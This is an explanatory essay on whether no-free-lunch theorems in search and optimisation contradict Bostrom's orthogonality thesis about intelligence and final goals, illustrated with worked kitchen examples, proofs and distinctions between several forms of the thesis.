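# Whether no-free-lunch theorems undermine the orthogonality thesis

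## What do the no-free-lunch theorem and the orthogonality thesis say?

The no-free-lunch theorem is a mathematical result about search methods, which look for good solutions among many possible ones. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so picking solutions at random does as well on that average as any other method. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about minds, especially artificial ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. Roughly, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake.

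The no-free-lunch theorem appears to conflict with the orthogonality thesis because defenders of the thesis often imagine an all-purpose planner, a machine that accepts any goal and works out how to achieve it. Such a planner searches among possible plans. If no search method is any good across all goals, then it seems nobody could build such a machine, and the defence fails.

The orthogonality thesis is important in debates about advanced AI. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry, lists two practical claims that depend on it: that people could build a benevolent AI, and that if they tried and failed, the AI would not become benevolent on its own.

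### Search by trial and error

Suppose a cook wants to adjust a soup to one guest's taste. The cook can set the salt, lemon and chilli to any of ten levels each, including none, which makes 1,000 possible soups. Each soup is a candidate. The guest would give each soup a whole-number mark from one to ten, and the objective function is the rule that assigns these marks. It can be written as a table with 1,000 rows, one for each soup. The cook wants to find the soup with the highest mark but starts without knowing any of the marks.

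A search method is a procedure for choosing which candidate to try next, given the candidates and values seen so far. In hill climbing, for example, the cook makes a soup, then makes its neighbours (one notch more or less of a single ingredient), moves to whichever got the best mark, and repeats. In random search, the cook ignores the marks and draws the 1,000 recipes from a hat one by one, without putting any back.

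Both methods are forms of black-box search, in which the only way to learn about the objective is to try candidates and see their values. A cook who already knows that this guest gives a one to anything containing chilli is not doing black-box search, because the cook can rule out 900 recipes without cooking them.

Wolpert and Macready assumed a finite number of candidates and a finite number of possible values, a condition that any digital computer meets. They measured effort by the number of different candidates a method tries, so trying the same candidate twice counts once, and a hill climber's total includes the neighbours it rejects. Computation between trials doesn't count. Their definition of a search method covers most of the popular general-purpose techniques of the period, such as evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection, and simulated annealing, which borrows from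 statistical mechanics. It excludes branch and bound, which uses information about the problem's structure by relying on the values of partial solutions.

### The theorem

Wolpert and Macready wrote the paper because researchers had grown interested in general-purpose algorithms, which they could apply to almost any optimisation problem while knowing little about it. In practice, serious users still matched the algorithm to the problem, mostly by rule of thumb, and Wolpert and Macready asked whether one could analyse that matching formally. Specifically, they asked how, for any two search methods, the set of problems on which the first beats the second compares with the set on which the second beats the first.

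The two sets balance exactly, so every search method has the same average performance over all possible objective functions. Wolpert and Macready give a counterintuitive example: averaged over all objectives, hill climbing is no better at finding a maximum than hill descending or random search.

In the kitchen, "all possible objectives" means every way of filling in the guest's table. With ten possible marks for each of 1,000 soups, there are 10 to the power of 1,000 such tables, and the average weights them equally. This equal weighting is the uniform prior, the assumption that every possible objective function is equally likely. Under it, the cook who climbs towards better soups, the cook who moves to the worst neighbour each time, and the cook with the hat all do equally well on average after any given number of tastings. This holds whether one judges them by the best mark found so far,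 the average mark, or any other measure that depends only on the marks they have seen. The proof counts the tables and shows that, across all of them, the marks already seen give no information about the marks still to come.

A method that beats random search on some objectives must therefore do worse than random search on the others, by an amount that cancels the gain. This is why the theorem is called "no free lunch". Wolpert and Macready concluded that a user who knows something about a problem but does not build that knowledge into the algorithm has no formal assurance that the algorithm will work.

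### The thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with each point standing for a possible agent. For example, a highly intelligent machine might have as its only final goal to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the digits of pi for ever, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

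Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is narrower than wisdom or good sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with that judgment, because the man might still be superb at working out how to get what he wants, and the thesis concerns only that skill. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a machine could be an excellent planner and lack the ability to grasp them.

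Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal. He also notes that an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent machine some particular goal. Later writers have separated weaker and stronger forms of the thesis.

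The orthogonality thesis denies that being intelligent gives an agent particular goals. Arbital gives a typical example of the opposing view, in which engineers build an AI to make paperclips, and the AI thinks the matter over, finds the goal stupid, and decides to value all sapient life instead.

### An agent with a replaceable goal

The most direct way to argue for the thesis is to describe a machine for which it would obviously be true. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), a blog essay, clearly describes such a machine, with three separate parts. The world model predicts which outcome each action leads to. The objective, which the essay calls a reward function, ranks the outcomes. The planner uses both to look for the plan with the best predicted result. This machine can be called a planner-plus-objective agent, and the important point is that an engineer could replace any one part without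 changing the other two.

In Bostrom's paperclip example, the planner might consider the plan "buy ten tonnes of steel wire and a bending machine". The world model predicts that this will lead to about ten million paperclips, at a gram each. The objective counts paperclips, so the plan scores ten million. The planner compares this score with those of other plans and keeps the best plan. If an engineer replaces the objective with one that counts computed digits of pi, the machine is as clever as before but pursues a different goal. The world model still predicts the paperclips just as accurately, but the wire plan now scores zero and "rent a thousand processors" scores highest.

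Bostrom relies on this picture when he writes that intelligent search for plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". Armstrong is more explicit in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Economists and computer scientists often model a rational agent as one that maximises a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Armstrong argues that if engineers built an AI on that model and wrote the utility function into its program, the thesis would be trivially true, since they could substitute any function they liked. He also points to AIXI, a theoretical agent that outperforms every other at collecting reward, up to a finite constant, and works with any reward signal it is given. No computer can run AIXI, though computable approximations exist. Armstrong offers other arguments for neural networks, evolved programs and human beings, which have no clear and separate utility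 function.

Arbital makes a similar argument with a thought experiment. Aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would then need to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces a great many. Neither question is especially hard, and neither becomes harder if the one asking wants paperclips for their own sake rather than for payment. So an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should be possible too.

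Some writers expect real AI to take this general form. Liron (2023), in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, coined the term "goal-complete" for an AI that takes an arbitrary goal as input and outputs actions that effectively steer the future towards it. Liron expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to converge on goal-completeness, much as general-purpose computers, which can run any program, replaced the special-purpose circuits that once drove arcade games and microwave ovens.

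### Patterned and patternless objectives

The dispute also repeatedly involves Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A one-line program can print a string of 1,000 binary digits that consists of "01" written 500 times, and a string a thousand times longer would need a program only a few characters longer. Such a string is compressible, meaning that its shortest program is much shorter than the string itself. For a record of 1,000 coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, there is almost certainly no shorter way to produce it than to write the whole record inside the program. Most strings are incompressible in this way. There are 2 to the power of 1,000 strings of 1,000 digits but fewer than 2 to the power of 990 programs that are at least eleven digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by that much.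 The same distinction applies to objective functions, since the guest's table of marks can be written out as a string. A table is compressible if a short rule fills in all 1,000 rows, such as "Ten marks at salt level five, one mark off for each level away from it". A table filled in by rolling a ten-sided die for each soup has no such rule.

### The objection

With these pieces in place, the argument from the theorem against the thesis has three premises and a conclusion:

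1. The argument for the orthogonality thesis needs a planner that works for any final goal.
2. A final goal is an objective function. It gives a value to every outcome, and therefore, by way of the world model, to every plan that leads to an outcome.
3. Averaged over all objective functions, no search method beats random search.
4. So no planner works for any final goal, if "works" means that it does better than choosing plans at random.

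Razied made almost exactly this argument in the comments on *Goal-completeness is like Turing-completeness for AGI*. Razied wrote that a goal specifies a function to optimise, and that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all functions, so a superintelligence does no better than a generator of random actions when averaged over every goal. Another commenter replied that the theorem has no bearing on a world like ours, which is only a small part of what is mathematically possible. Razied answered that this confuses the candidates, which are the possible arrangements of the world, with the objectives, which are all the ways of assigning values to those arrangements. On this view, physics may limit which arrangements are possible, but no physical law limits how values can be assigned to them.

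Most goals in that collection look nothing like "make paperclips". Razied's example is a goal that specifies a location for every atom in the universe. The goals that people care about are a tiny subset, and on this view progress in AI consists of biasing systems towards that subset. Razied also focused on the word "effectively" in Liron's definition. A machine that tries random actions forever will eventually achieve any reachable goal, so merely accepting arbitrary goals is easy. The hard part is pursuing them better than chance, which the theorem seems to rule out.

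The objection also appears in more formal settings, usually against general intelligence and not the thesis itself. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) reports, without adopting it, the argument that if every possible output of a problem is equally likely, no method is better than any other on average, so a general-purpose system is impossible, and so is the concept of general intelligence. He attributes that conclusion to a 2009 paper by Edmonds. The AI researcher François Chollet has used the theorem similarly. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site about the risks of AI, some people infer from this that worries about AGI are overblown.

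*Orthogonality is expensive* uses the no-free-lunch theorem to make a milder claim, that an agent with a fully replaceable goal is possible but takes far more resources to build and run than a specialised one.

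## Why do all search methods tie when averaged over every objective?

The objection to the orthogonality thesis depends on a theorem with a short proof. Toussaint (2024) calls it "an almost trivial theorem" in *No Free Lunch*, lecture slides for an optimisation course, and adds that the hard part is what to make of it. The proof shows exactly why clever search has no advantage on average, and how little has to change before it does.

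### The formal statement

Let N be the number of candidates and K the number of values an objective can assign. Each of the N candidates can have any of the K values, so there are K to the power of N possible objectives. Now run a search method A on an objective f for m tries, and write down the values it finds, in order, as a list d. If the cook from the previous section tastes three soups with the guest, d might be "four, seven, two". Write P(d | f, m, A) for the probability that method A finds exactly the list d in m tries on objective f. The theorem that Wolpert and Macready proved is that, for any two methods A and B and any list d,

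Σ_f P(d | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, B)

where Σ_f means "add up over every possible objective f".

A search method that involves no chance always produces the same list on the same objective. Each probability in the formula is then either one or zero, so the sum counts the objectives on which the method produces d. That count is the same for every such method. In the kitchen, exactly 10^997 of the 10^1,000 possible tables give the cook the marks four, seven, two, whichever three soups the cook makes and however the cook chooses them.

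Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem in terms of scores. A score is anything computed from the list, such as the number of tastings before the first ten. For each possible score, every method earns that score on the same number of objectives. For example, hill climbing and hill descending reach a ten within five tastings on the same number of tables. This is stronger than equal averages, because it also means that no method can offer steadier results in exchange for a lower average.

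### The proof

Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* gives an argument that needs almost no mathematics. It imagines an adversary inside the black box who makes up the objective as the search goes along. In the kitchen example, the adversary is a guest who cannot taste. Whenever the cook brings a new soup, the guest rolls a ten-sided die, announces the result as the mark, and writes it down so that the same soup would get the same mark again.

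The cook's strategy makes no difference with this guest, because each mark is a die roll whatever the cook does. The guest's marks also follow the uniform prior. Rolling a die for each of the 1,000 soups makes every possible table of marks equally likely, whether the guest rolls all 1,000 dice before dinner or one at a time as the soups arrive. So the average result over all tables is the average result with this guest, which is the same for every method.

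Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on the number of tries, counting objectives at each step. Every method has to choose its first candidate before it has seen any values. Whichever candidate it chooses, one in K of all objectives gives that candidate any particular value, where K is the number of possible values. Suppose the method has now made m tries and found the list of values d. The objectives that still fit d agree on the m candidates already tried, but between them they contain every possible combination of values for the rest. They therefore divide evenly into K groups according to the value they give the next candidate, whichever untried candidate the method picks and however much calculation it does first. The choice cannot affect the chances of finding a good value. Since this is true at every step, the number of objectives that produce any given list is the same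 for all methods. After m tries it is K to the power of N minus m, where N is the number of candidates.

One tasting rules out nine tenths of the tables, but among those that remain, every mark is equally common for each soup the cook hasn't made. People expect hill climbing to work because they expect a soup one notch of salt away from one that scored nine to be good as well. Across all the remaining tables, that soup is as likely to get a one as a ten.

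The proof also covers methods that pick randomly among the untried candidates at each step, whatever probabilities they use. Every untried candidate has the same odds of yielding a given value, so a random pick has those odds too. Random search is one of these methods, so it ties with the others.

### Three candidates and eight objectives

The smallest interesting case has three candidates, a, b and c, each with a value of 0 or 1, where 1 is good. That makes eight objectives, few enough to write out in full. The string 011, for instance, stands for the objective that assigns 0 to a and 1 to both b and c.

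The table lists the values that two search methods find, in the order they find them. The first method always tries a, then b, then c. The second is adaptive, meaning that what it finds affects what it tries next. It starts with a, then tries b if a has the value 1 or c if a has the value 0.

| Objective (a, b, c) | Fixed order finds | A 1 within two tries? | Adaptive method finds | A 1 within two tries? |
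|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0, 0 | no | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| 001 | 0, 0, 1 | no | 0, 1, 0 | yes |
| 010 | 0, 1, 0 | yes | 0, 0, 1 | no |
| 011 | 0, 1, 1 | yes | 0, 1, 1 | yes |
| 100 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | 1, 0, 0 | yes |
| 101 | 1, 0, 1 | yes | 1, 0, 1 | yes |
| 110 | 1, 1, 0 | yes | 1, 1, 0 | yes |
| 111 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | 1, 1, 1 | yes |

Each method finds a 1 within two tries on six of the eight objectives. The adaptive method does better on 001 and worse on 010, so the two methods tie.

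Both methods also produce the same eight lists, although the adaptive method produces two of them on different objectives than the other method does. English proves in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* that any method that eventually tries every candidate once produces each possible list on exactly one objective. Suppose a method produced the same full list on two objectives. It would start with the same candidate on both, find the same value, therefore choose the same second candidate, and so on to the end. The two objectives would then agree on every candidate, so they would be the same objective. Since there are as many lists as objectives, each list appears exactly once. Any score that depends only on the list therefore has the same total over all objectives, whichever of these methods is used.

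Now suppose that only four of the eight objectives can occur: 000, 001, 011 and 111. These are the ones in which the value never falls from a to b to c. For example, a, b and c might be soups with a little, a moderate amount and a lot of salt, for a guest who accepts any soup that is salty enough. Under the four objectives, the guest accepts none of the soups, only c, both b and c, or all three.

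The tie disappears. Trying c first finds a 1 immediately on three of the four objectives, trying b first does so on two, and trying a first does so on only one. Starting with c has an advantage only because it suits the objectives that can occur. On the mirror-image set, 000, 100, 110 and 111, it would be the worst start, succeeding immediately on one objective in four.

### What the theorem assumes

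Wolpert and Macready's theorem compares search methods under specific conditions, each of which affects how far the result applies to planners.

The theorem requires the sets of candidates and values to be finite. Mathematicians have not settled on a single extension to continuous problems, such as choosing an exact temperature. Toussaint reports an argument by Auger and Teytaud (2008) that no proper probability distribution over functions on a continuous domain makes the values at different points independent, so some methods must be better than others there. He says the mathematics is beyond his expertise, but he thinks the main point survives: if knowing the value at one point doesn't help predict values elsewhere, except perhaps very close by, no method can search intelligently beyond avoiding near-repeats. The finite condition barely weakens the objection about planners, since planners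 that run on digital computers meet it.

The tie also requires that a method never try the same candidate twice, or that repeats be left out of the count. Suppose a method tries a and then tries a again. It finds a 1 within two tries on only four of the eight objectives in the table, compared with six for the other methods. So when repeats count, methods that avoid them do better on average across all objectives. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows formally that the theorem's conditions fail for methods that revisit candidates. Many popular methods do revisit them, including standard versions of evolutionary algorithms and simulated annealing, but Igel and Toussaint note that one can fix this by giving the method a database of the candidates it has tried.

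The theorem applies only to black-box search. Culberson illustrates this kind of search with a scene from the film *UHF*, in which a blind man tries to solve a Rubik's cube by giving it a random twist, asking his friend whether it is solved, and twisting it again when the friend says no. A sighted person would use the colours to work out which moves to make, so the theorem doesn't cover their search. A later section discusses which of the two a planner that knows its own goal resembles.

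Finally, performance depends only on the values found, not on computing time, so a method that computes for a week between tries counts as equal to one that picks its next candidate instantly. If computing time counted, the elaborate methods would do worse on average, because their extra computation would take time without improving their average results. English concludes that, for the great majority of objectives, no strategy is better than visiting a large number of candidates as quickly as possible.

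Two search methods with equal totals over all objectives can still differ in how badly one loses to the other. Wolpert and Macready construct an example with three candidates and three values, scoring each method on its first two tries. The first method beats the second by two points on one objective and never loses to it by two points. Their totals are equal because the second method wins by smaller margins on other objectives. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid a bad defeat by a rival method could therefore have a reason to prefer the first, even if every objective were equally likely. Wolpert and Macready wrote that very little was known about how common such cases are.

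They also proved a version for objectives that change during the search, as when a guest's taste shifts over the evening. Averaged over all the ways the objective could change from one try to the next, all methods again tie on every try after the first. If the searcher knows how the objective will change, some methods can do better than others. In one of their examples, all the values shift by one place after each try, and a method that moves with them finds the same value every time.

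### Exactly when the tie holds

The original theorem averages over all objectives, but the four salt objectives show that the tie can fail on a smaller set. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition for a tie when every objective in the set has equal weight. As Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) restate it in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, all methods tie on a set if and only if it is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any objective's values among the candidates always gives an objective in the set.

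The set containing 001, 010 and 100 is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any member gives a member of the set. Whichever candidate a method tries first, it finds the 1 immediately on one objective in three. The salt set is not closed, because shuffling the values of 001 can give 010, which isn't in it. Closing the set would mean adding 010, 100, 101 and 110, which restores all eight objectives and the tie.

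The proof with the die no longer works for closed sets in general, because the values found so far can carry information about the remaining ones. If a cook knows that a guest likes exactly one of three soups, and the guest dislikes the first, then the chance that each remaining soup is the good one rises from one in three to one in two. The cook still has no reason to choose one over the other. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) generalizes this point by showing that even if the searcher knows how many of the untried candidates have each value, every arrangement of those values remains equally likely.

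So the methods tie whenever the searcher knows nothing about which candidates have the good values, even if the values depend on one another.

Igel and Toussaint extended the condition to cases where some objectives are more likely than others. An objective's histogram is the number of candidates with each value. For example, 001, 010 and 100 have the same histogram, with two 0s and one 1. All methods tie on every possible score if and only if objectives with the same histogram are equally likely. Everitt and colleagues date this result to 2004.

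The uniform prior satisfies the condition, but so do many priors that are far from uniform. Suppose each candidate independently has a one in ten chance of being good. Then 000 has a probability of 72.9%, each of the three objectives with a single 1 has 8.1%, each of the three with two has 0.9%, and 111 has 0.1%. These probabilities are very unequal, but objectives with the same histogram always have the same probability, so every method has the same 19% chance of finding a 1 within two tries. It is therefore not enough to reply to the objection that some objectives are more likely than others. For methods to perform differently on average, some arrangements of the same values must be more likely than others.

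Nothing weaker will do, because any such favouritism gives some method an edge. Suppose 001 is more likely than 100, and one method tries a, b, c while another tries c, b, a. A method scores a point for finding exactly the list "0, 0, 1" and nothing for any other list. The first method scores when the objective is 001 and the second when it is 100, so the first does better on average. Neither method reacts to what it finds, as Everitt and colleagues point out, so a suitable fixed order is enough to exploit the difference.

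Nobody would want that particular score for its own sake, which limits the value of breaking the tie. Consider the set containing only the objectives 001 and 110, which is not closed under permutation. If the score is whether the first try finds a 1, all methods still tie, because each candidate is good on exactly one of the two objectives. With two tries, testing a and then c finds a 1 on both objectives, while testing a and then b does so on only one. Igel and Toussaint, borrowing a joke from other researchers, say that breaking closure under permutation makes at least a "Free Appetizer" possible.

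### How often the condition holds

Because the condition is exact, we can count the sets that meet it, as Igel and Toussaint do in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. A closed set that contains one objective must contain every objective with the same histogram, so closed sets are made of whole blocks of such objectives. With three candidates and two values, there are four blocks: 000, the three objectives with one 1, the three with two, and 111. Each block is either in or out, which gives 2^4 = 16 combinations, including the empty set. So 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of objectives are closed.

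The proportion falls very quickly as the problem grows. With eight candidates and two values, there are nine blocks and so 511 closed sets, out of about 10 to the power of 77 sets altogether. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, that is a proportion of about 4 in 10 to the power of 75. (Their paper prints a far smaller figure for this case, which does not agree with the formula.)

They also show that some ordinary restrictions break closure. Suppose a cook knows only that soups one notch of one ingredient apart never differ by more than three marks. The set of tables that fit this rule will include one that gives some soup a two and a distant soup a nine. Shuffling the marks can put the two and the nine next to each other, which breaks the rule, so the shuffled table is outside the set. A limit on the number of peaks in a table breaks closure in a similar way.

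The counting result does not answer the objection. The count gives equal weight to every set of objectives, and almost all of those sets are arbitrary collections that nobody would have a reason to consider. The objection is about the set of all possible goals, which is closed under permutation. This report discusses whether that is the right set to average over, with every member weighted equally, in a later section.

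### How well does random search do?

The theorem only compares search methods with one another, so a method that does no better than random search can still do well. How well they all do depends on what counts as success, and by some standards they all do very well.

With the guest who rolls a ten-sided die, each new soup has a one in ten chance of getting a ten. The chance of making 44 new soups without a ten is 0.9 to the power of 44, or slightly under 1%. So averaged over all 10 to the power of 1,000 tables, a cook using any method has a better than 99% chance of finding one with full marks among the 1,000 possible soups within 44 tastings.

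A similar calculation works when the aim is to find a candidate that ranks among the best 1%, whatever its actual value. A random candidate misses the top 1% with a probability of 0.99, so m random candidates all miss it with a probability of about 0.99^m, which falls below 1% at m = 459. Whether there are a billion candidates or a billion billion, 459 random tries have a 99% chance of finding one in the top 1%. A small domain takes fewer tries because the search never repeats a candidate, so the cook with 1,000 soups would need about 370 tastings.

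English uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the typical function is easy to optimise. In his example, with about four billion candidates and a million tries, only about one in 22,000 of the possible search orders fails to reach the best 0.001% of candidates. English also shows that the result doesn't depend on averaging over randomly chosen objectives. Almost every individual objective has a nearly incompressible table of values, in which good values must be about as common as bad ones and spread evenly among the candidates. Otherwise, one could use the unevenness to compress the table.

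The second half of English's title is that learning is hard in the typical function. Suppose the cook has to guess each mark before the guest announces it. On a nearly incompressible table, any reasonably short program for guessing will be right about one time in ten, about as often as blind guessing. The same patternless table is therefore close to the worst case for prediction, even though finding a good entry in it is easy.

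A planner that receives a goal chosen uniformly at random and tries 459 plans at random will almost certainly find one that ranks above 99% of all possible plans for that goal. The theorem implies that the planner's intelligence is of no use to it on most goals, because a planner with no intelligence would do equally well. The objection to the orthogonality thesis therefore can't rely on the theorem to show that such a planner fails at most goals.

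The search takes much longer if only the single best candidate will do. Finding the best of N candidates takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average, since the best one is equally likely to be anywhere in the order in which the method tries them. For the cook, that means about 500 tastings. Igel and Toussaint give the general formula, which is that if n of the N candidates are good enough, finding one takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) tries on average. This is because, when the N candidates are lined up in the order in which the method will try them, the n good ones divide the others into n + 1 stretches of equal average length. The search has to get through the first stretch and then make one more try. If ten of the 1,000 soups would satisfy the guest, the cook needs 91 tastings on average.

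In a large domain, finding the best candidate is far harder than finding a very good one. Culberson shows that if objectives give every candidate a different value, so that exactly one is best, any method finds it within t tries on at most a fraction t/N of those objectives, where N is the number of candidates. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 binary digits, so a method that tries a billion of them will find the best one on at most about one objective in 10^21.

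Razied's example of a goal that specifies a location for every atom in the universe would be a needle objective if any other arrangement, however close, were worth nothing. Random search would then have almost no chance of achieving it.

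## Which forms of the orthogonality thesis could the theorem contradict?

Whether the no-free-lunch theorem and the orthogonality thesis can conflict depends on what exactly the thesis claims, and writers have used its name for at least four claims:

1. The possibility claim: for each final goal, some highly capable agent with that goal could exist.
2. The no-extra-difficulty claim: an agent that wants something for its own sake finds it no harder to get than anyone else would.
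3. The one-planner claim: a single planner can serve every goal well.
4. The separation claim: real intelligent systems keep their goals and their competence in separate parts.

Someone could accept the possibility claim and reject all the others.

### Every lock has a key

According to the possibility claim, for every goal G there is an agent A that is good at achieving it (∀G ∃A, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is"). According to the one-planner claim, there is a single agent A that is good at achieving every goal G (∃A ∀G). The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as every lock in a city can have a key that opens it without one key opening every lock.

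Suppose there are three soups, a, b and c, and three guests who each like exactly one soup. A cook gets one try with each guest and doesn't know which guest is at the table.

| Soup the cook tries | Guest who likes only a | Guest who likes only b | Guest who likes only c | Guests pleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | no | 1 |
| b | no | yes | no | 1 |
| c | no | no | yes | 1 |

The possibility claim means that every column contains at least one "yes", as is the case in this table. The one-planner claim means that some row contains only "yes", and no row here does. The no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that the totals on the right are equal, which is compatible with a "yes" in every column. But equal totals rule out a full row in any game where some method can fail, because if one row were full, every row would be, and every way of choosing soups would please every guest.

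Researchers who study black-box search build the order into their definitions. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, surveys work on how many tries such a search needs. She defines the difficulty of a class of objectives as the average number of tries that the best method needs on the objective in the class that is worst for it, so one method has to handle the whole class.

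In the earlier example, 1,000 guests each like exactly one of 1,000 soups, and no two like the same one. Random search needs 500.5 tastings on average for each guest. No method has a lower average across the class of all 1,000 guests, so none can do better on its worst guest, and the difficulty of the class is 500.5. A class containing only one of these guests has difficulty 1, because the best method for it starts with that guest's soup. The full class is hard only because one method has to serve every guest.

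### Could some agent exist for each goal?

Bostrom's thesis is a possibility claim. Two neighbouring points on his graph of intelligence and goals may stand for completely different machines. Arbital states that the thesis asserts "there exists at least one possible agent" with the goal somewhere in the whole space of designs, and that it need not hold for any particular design. For example, AIXI-tl, a computable version of AIXI, can care only about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so engineers would struggle to make it care about creating massive diamonds. This is compatible with the thesis if some other design could want diamonds.

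The theorem cannot contradict the possibility claim. For any single objective, some search method happens to start at the best candidate and so finds it on its first try. Wolpert and Macready suggest in a footnote that one might restrict the problems under study so that no algorithm is certain to "luck out" on its first try.

An intelligent agent can also have a lucky first guess, so it doesn't help a critic to object that the thesis is about intelligent agents rather than lucky methods. Take an agent as capable as any that could exist, and add an instruction to try soup number 412 first. The agent immediately finds the right soup for the guest who likes only number 412, and loses at most one try with any other guest. An engineer could add a similar instruction for any other objective. A theorem about averages over all objectives therefore can't show that a paperclip maximiser is impossible,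 though the added instruction isn't evidence that one is possible.

Positive evidence has to come from elsewhere, and Armstrong gives the most developed argument. He considers the thesis false if taken literally, so he narrows it with exceptions similar to Bostrom's. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple any agent that had them, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

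Excluding complicated goals removes most of the objectives in the theorem's average. There are about 10^90 different plans made up of 300 yes-or-no choices. A patternless objective over those plans would need a table with an entry for each one, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no agent could store it. This is a memory limit, and it would be just as serious if the no-free-lunch theorem were false.

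AIXI works with any reward signal, but no physical machine can run it. So Armstrong imagines a super-agent like AIXI, with the same impossible resources, whose task is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish the super-agent's goal. The super-agent would design the most effective agent that our world allows. Armstrong claims only that such a machine could exist, so the designer doesn't need to be possible.

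Armstrong also lists what someone who denies the thesis has to accept. There must be some goal G such that no training process or evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient agent that pursues it. A human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would fail even with a million years and huge resources. A wealthy society determined to achieve G directly would fail too, since it would itself count as an efficient agent with goal G. Armstrong thinks this last consequence contradicts everything we know about human nature.

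The thought experiment has a gap, because even the best possible agent for pursuing G might be bad at it, and then the super-agent's design would be bad too. The argument therefore works only for goals that something in our world could pursue successfully. But the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't help a critic exploit this gap, because the super-agent designs a machine for one goal and can design a completely different machine for the next. The argument begins with AIXI, a single agent that accepts every reward signal, but this doesn't matter because Armstrong could have imagined a different super-agent for each goal.

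Arbital also offers a simpler argument from the number of possible minds. If describing a mind takes a million binary digits, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 such descriptions, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. The entry acknowledges that a sceptic could make the same argument for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter compared it to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. There are infinitely many, and a theorem shows that none of them does. The commenter expected that theorems might similarly show that high intelligence restricts an agent's goals. Perhaps some will, but the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't, because it doesn't exclude any individual pairing of an agent with a goal.

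People who deny the possibility claim usually base their objection on morality. Armstrong cites Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. No-free-lunch theorems compare search methods, so they have no bearing on whether Gewirth was right.

Readers sometimes mistake the possibility claim for a claim about likelihood. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises Armstrong's wording for inviting this mistake. It suggests he meant that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but says his words more naturally mean that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any motivation. The theorem doesn't bear on the likelihood claim either, because likelihood depends on which agents people build and how.

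### Is a goal harder to pursue for its own sake?

Arbital's strong form of the thesis is the no-extra-difficulty claim, that an intelligent agent with a given goal faces no difficulty "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal". A problem is tractable if it can be solved with a feasible amount of computation, so the claim allows for goals that no agent could achieve.

Arbital gives two examples of goals that the proviso covers. One is to make the SHA-512 output for a complete description of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard function that scrambles any file into 512 binary digits. The other is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Even if the aliens who pay for paperclips offered a fortune for these, nobody could work out how to achieve either. Under the strong form, if people could achieve a result for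 pay, an agent that wants it for its own sake can do at least as well.

This comparison keeps the goal fixed and varies the reason for pursuing it. Suppose a guest likes exactly one of the 1,000 soups, and nothing about the guest hints at which one. A cook whom aliens will pay for finding it needs about 500 tastings on average. A cook who only wants to please this guest can make the soups in the same order, so also needs about 500. In the table of three guests, the theorem compares row totals, while the strong form compares two agents within one column. The proviso allows for the objective being hard for both agents.

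The theorem counts only how many candidates a method evaluates, and by that measure no single objective is hard, because some method tries the best candidate first. So "intractable" has to mean hard for someone who must work out the answer. Arbital restates the claim this way, judging difficulty by how well "you (or a superintelligent version of you)" could do if aliens paid for the result.

If the proviso had no limits, a defender could call a goal intractable whenever an agent pursuing it did badly, and nothing would count as a counterexample. Arbital therefore counts only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve the goal in the outside world as part of the goal's tractability. An agent may also have to work out how to make sure that it keeps pursuing the goal, or what kind of successor would share it. If these problems turned out to be especially hard for every goal except being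 nice to all sapient life, the thesis would be false. According to the entry, the claim is meant to be true in practice and not by definition.

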